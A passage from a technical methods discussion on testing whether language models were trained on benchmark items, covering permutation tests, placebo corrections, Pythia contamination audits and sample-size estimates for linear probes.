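To judge whether T is unusually large, Braun uses a permutation test that trains new probes for every shuffle of the labels. Resampling the test items while keeping the trained probes fixed would miss the variation in the probes. In the simulations, this resampling test had a false positive rate of up to 0.087, while the permutation test's rate stayed at or below 0.025.

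Refitting thousands of probes would normally take hours, but ridge regression allows a shortcut. Using the earlier solution for w, the score of a held-out item x is

w·x = [xᵀXᵀ(XXᵀ + λI)⁻¹]y.

The part in brackets depends on the activations and the penalty but not on the labels, so a researcher can calculate it once for every held-out item and then multiply it by each new set of labels. With 1,000 items per set and 2,048 dimensions, this preparation took 6.5 seconds. Two thousand shuffles then took 2.4 seconds, compared with an estimated 1.9 hours for retraining the probe for each shuffle. This shortcut doesn't work for logistic regression, because its scores are not a fixed weighted sum of the labels.

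Treder (2018), in *Cross-validation in high-dimensional spaces*, gives a related method that trains the probe only once, on all the data. Let H be the matrix that turns the labels into the probe's fitted scores. For a test fold, the errors that the probe would have made without those items are

(I − H_test)⁻¹(y_test − ŷ_test),

where ŷ_test contains the fitted scores and H_test is the part of H that belongs to the fold. When the fold is a single item, this means dividing its error by 1 − h, where h is the influence of the item's own label on its score. Suppose an item has the label +1, a fitted score of 0.8 and h = 0.9. Its error of 0.2 becomes 2, so the held-out score is −1. The probe classified the item correctly only because it had trained on it. Treder found the method up to 10,000 times faster than retraining, depending on the numbers of features and samples.

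Both shortcuts require the same penalty for every shuffle. Braun chooses the penalty on an inner split of the training data, which would normally involve using the labels. A strict permutation test requires repeating that choice for each shuffle, which would reduce the computation the shortcuts save.

### Audits of Pythia

Braun then audited two Pythia models, with 160 and 410 million parameters. Both were trained on the Pile, a public text collection with an official held-out set. Braun ran three comparisons on each model. One used WikiMIA, and the other two compared training text with held-out text from the Pile's GitHub and Wikipedia sections.

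On WikiMIA, the surface-feature baseline was about 86 percent accurate without using either model, so the protocol was inconclusive. On the four Pile comparisons, the baseline was between 49.0 and 52.1 percent accurate, and the protocol found no sign of contamination. The Pythia models had been trained on one side of each comparison, but most of that text had appeared only about once in their training. Earlier methods had also performed close to chance on such data.

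The placebo accuracies varied across layers by 2.7 to 3.9 points on the Pile and by 12.6 to 29.1 points on WikiMIA. Across the six audits, this variation correlated at 0.87 with the accuracy of the surface-feature baseline. Braun takes this as a sign that the correction is largest where it is most needed. But the six points form two clusters, one for each source, so the correlation mostly reflects a single difference between the Pile and WikiMIA.

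The p-values on the Pile were 0.94, 0.94, 0.96 and 1.00, which Braun counts as a successful negative control. But they are suspiciously high, because a well-calibrated test with no effect to detect should give p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1. Even if we count the two models' results on each section as a single result, the chance of both sections giving at least 0.94 is about 0.4 percent.

One possible cause is that the placebo overcorrects. The actual Pile sets were almost indistinguishable as text, but dividing a reference set by any surface feature creates some difference. In all four cases the uncorrected contrast was negative and the placebo's contrast was positive, so subtracting the placebo's contrast pushed the result further below zero. A test with this bias would rarely raise a false alarm, but it could easily miss real contamination.

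### A correction that varied more than the null

The most informative test used 1.4-billion-parameter models that Oren and colleagues had contaminated on purpose. They had mixed a random part of PIQA, a benchmark about everyday physical tasks, into the training data. The remaining items form an ideal reference set because they were left out at random, so the surface-feature baseline was close to chance, at 50.8 to 51.5 percent.

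Braun compared 1,000 items that had appeared either 7 or 50 times in the training data with items that had not. The probe read either the full record (about 44 words) or only the question (about 7 words). The table gives two p-values for each test, one that treats the placebo estimate as exact and one that accounts for its uncertainty.

| Times in training | Text read | Corrected contrast | p, placebo exact | Placebo spread ÷ null spread | p, placebo uncertain |
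|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Full record | +0.0035 | 0.210 | 1.30 | 0.312 |
| 50 | Question only | +0.0049 | 0.080 | 1.56 | 0.221 |
| 7 | Full record | +0.0108 | 0.0075 | 1.31 | 0.0745 |
| 7 | Question only | −0.0046 | 0.909 | 1.30 | 0.803 |

One test gave p = 0.0075 when the placebo was treated as exact. The model had trained on the items, but this result was poor evidence of that. It came from the model that had seen the items 7 times, while the model that had seen them 50 times gave weaker results. It was not significant without the placebo correction, and the question-only probe on the same items gave a contrast of the opposite sign. A researcher who had run only this test would probably have reported contamination.

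The correction depends on a random split of the reference set. When Braun repeated it with eight different splits, the placebo contrast had a standard deviation 1.30 to 1.56 times that of the permutation null. The placebo contrast, which is subtracted to remove a bias, was therefore noisier than the statistic being tested. The permutation test did not account for this noise because it used the same placebo estimate for every shuffle.

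Braun corrects the p-value by adding random noise with the placebo's standard deviation to each shuffled result. The correction can also be approximated by hand. If the null has a standard deviation of 1 and the placebo estimate has an independent standard deviation of r, their combined standard deviation is √(1 + r²). For r = 1.31, this is 1.65. A p-value of 0.0075 corresponds to 2.43 standard deviations, and dividing by 1.65 leaves 1.47, or p = 0.07. This is close to the published value of 0.0745, for which the protocol gives no verdict.

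The simulations had not revealed the problem because they divided the reference set by a variable closely related to the property that caused the surface difference. In real text, a researcher doesn't know that property and has to use a rough substitute such as length. When Braun made the substitute worse in simulation, the placebo's standard deviation rose about twentyfold. In a separate simulation, a poor substitute lowered the chance of detecting a planted signal from 0.825 to 0.450, while the false positive rate stayed at or below 5 percent.

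Averaging the placebo over many random splits should help. If the splits are independent, averaging eight would reduce a ratio of 1.31 to about 0.46. Averaging would not remove the uncertainty from having only one sample of reference items, and repeated splits of that sample can't measure that uncertainty.

None of the tests showed contamination, although the models had trained on the suspect items up to 50 times. The models may have kept no trace that a linear probe can detect before the answer, or the test may have been too weak to find one. Braun could not convert the effect sizes from the simulations into a number of repetitions, so the results don't distinguish between these explanations.

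Shihab and colleagues give a rough formula for the required sample size. Let e be the difference in average score between seen and unseen items, divided by the standard deviation among unseen items. If every suspect item is contaminated, a test at the 0.05 level with 80 percent power needs about (2.486/e)² suspect items. This assumes the average for unseen items is known very precisely. When 1,000 seen items are compared with 1,000 unseen ones, the effective sample size in the formula is 500, so the smallest detectable e is 0.11, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.53.

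The probe by Liu and colleagues had AUROCs of 0.540 and 0.519 on contaminated models, so 1,000 items may be barely enough to detect effects of that size. The formula is for a score chosen in advance, but Braun has to train the probe on the same items and tests only for changes with depth, so that test probably needs more items. The formula is only a guide, since it gave unreliable sample sizes in all nine cases where Shihab and colleagues tested it directly.

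### Matching the control and counting its noise

A control concept read from the same layer as the target avoids the bias from unequal dimensions. In the comparison of courtesy with time of day, both probes work in the same 4,096 dimensions, and the activations vary in roughly the same way within each class. The similar variation matters because, in the general form of Dobriban and Wager's formula, accuracy depends on both the number of directions and how unevenly the variance is spread over them. A baseline of word counts or character sequences differs from the activations in both respects, so it is safer for checking the texts than for calculating an excess.

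The researcher still has to match the number of examples. If two concepts are equally separable but one has half as many training prompts, the formula gives accuracies such as 0.652 and 0.625. That difference of almost three points would look like an excess.

When testing for contamination, a second model can be a closer control than other text. Shihab and colleagues continued training Pythia-160M on ordinary text mixed with 200 benchmark items, and trained a matched copy without those items. They measured the difference between exposed and held-out items in the contaminated model, then subtracted the same difference in the clean one. Exact copies had the largest effect, followed by paraphrases and then items with shuffled words. An apparent effect of training on the answers alone turned out to be drift in the baseline. This design compares the same items in both models, so differences in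 their wording largely cancel, but it requires control over training.

An excess measured against a matched control is still an estimate. In the courtesy example, the excess of 0.06 was 2.6 standard errors above zero, but the standard error of 0.023 did not include the uncertainty from the choice of control concept.

Suppose the true excess varies across suitable control concepts with a standard deviation of 0.03. For one control chosen at random, the standard error becomes

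√(0.023² + 0.03²) = 0.038,

and the same excess is only 1.6 standard errors above zero. With the average of nine controls, the contribution from the choice of control falls to 0.01, and the excess is again about 2.4 standard errors above zero.
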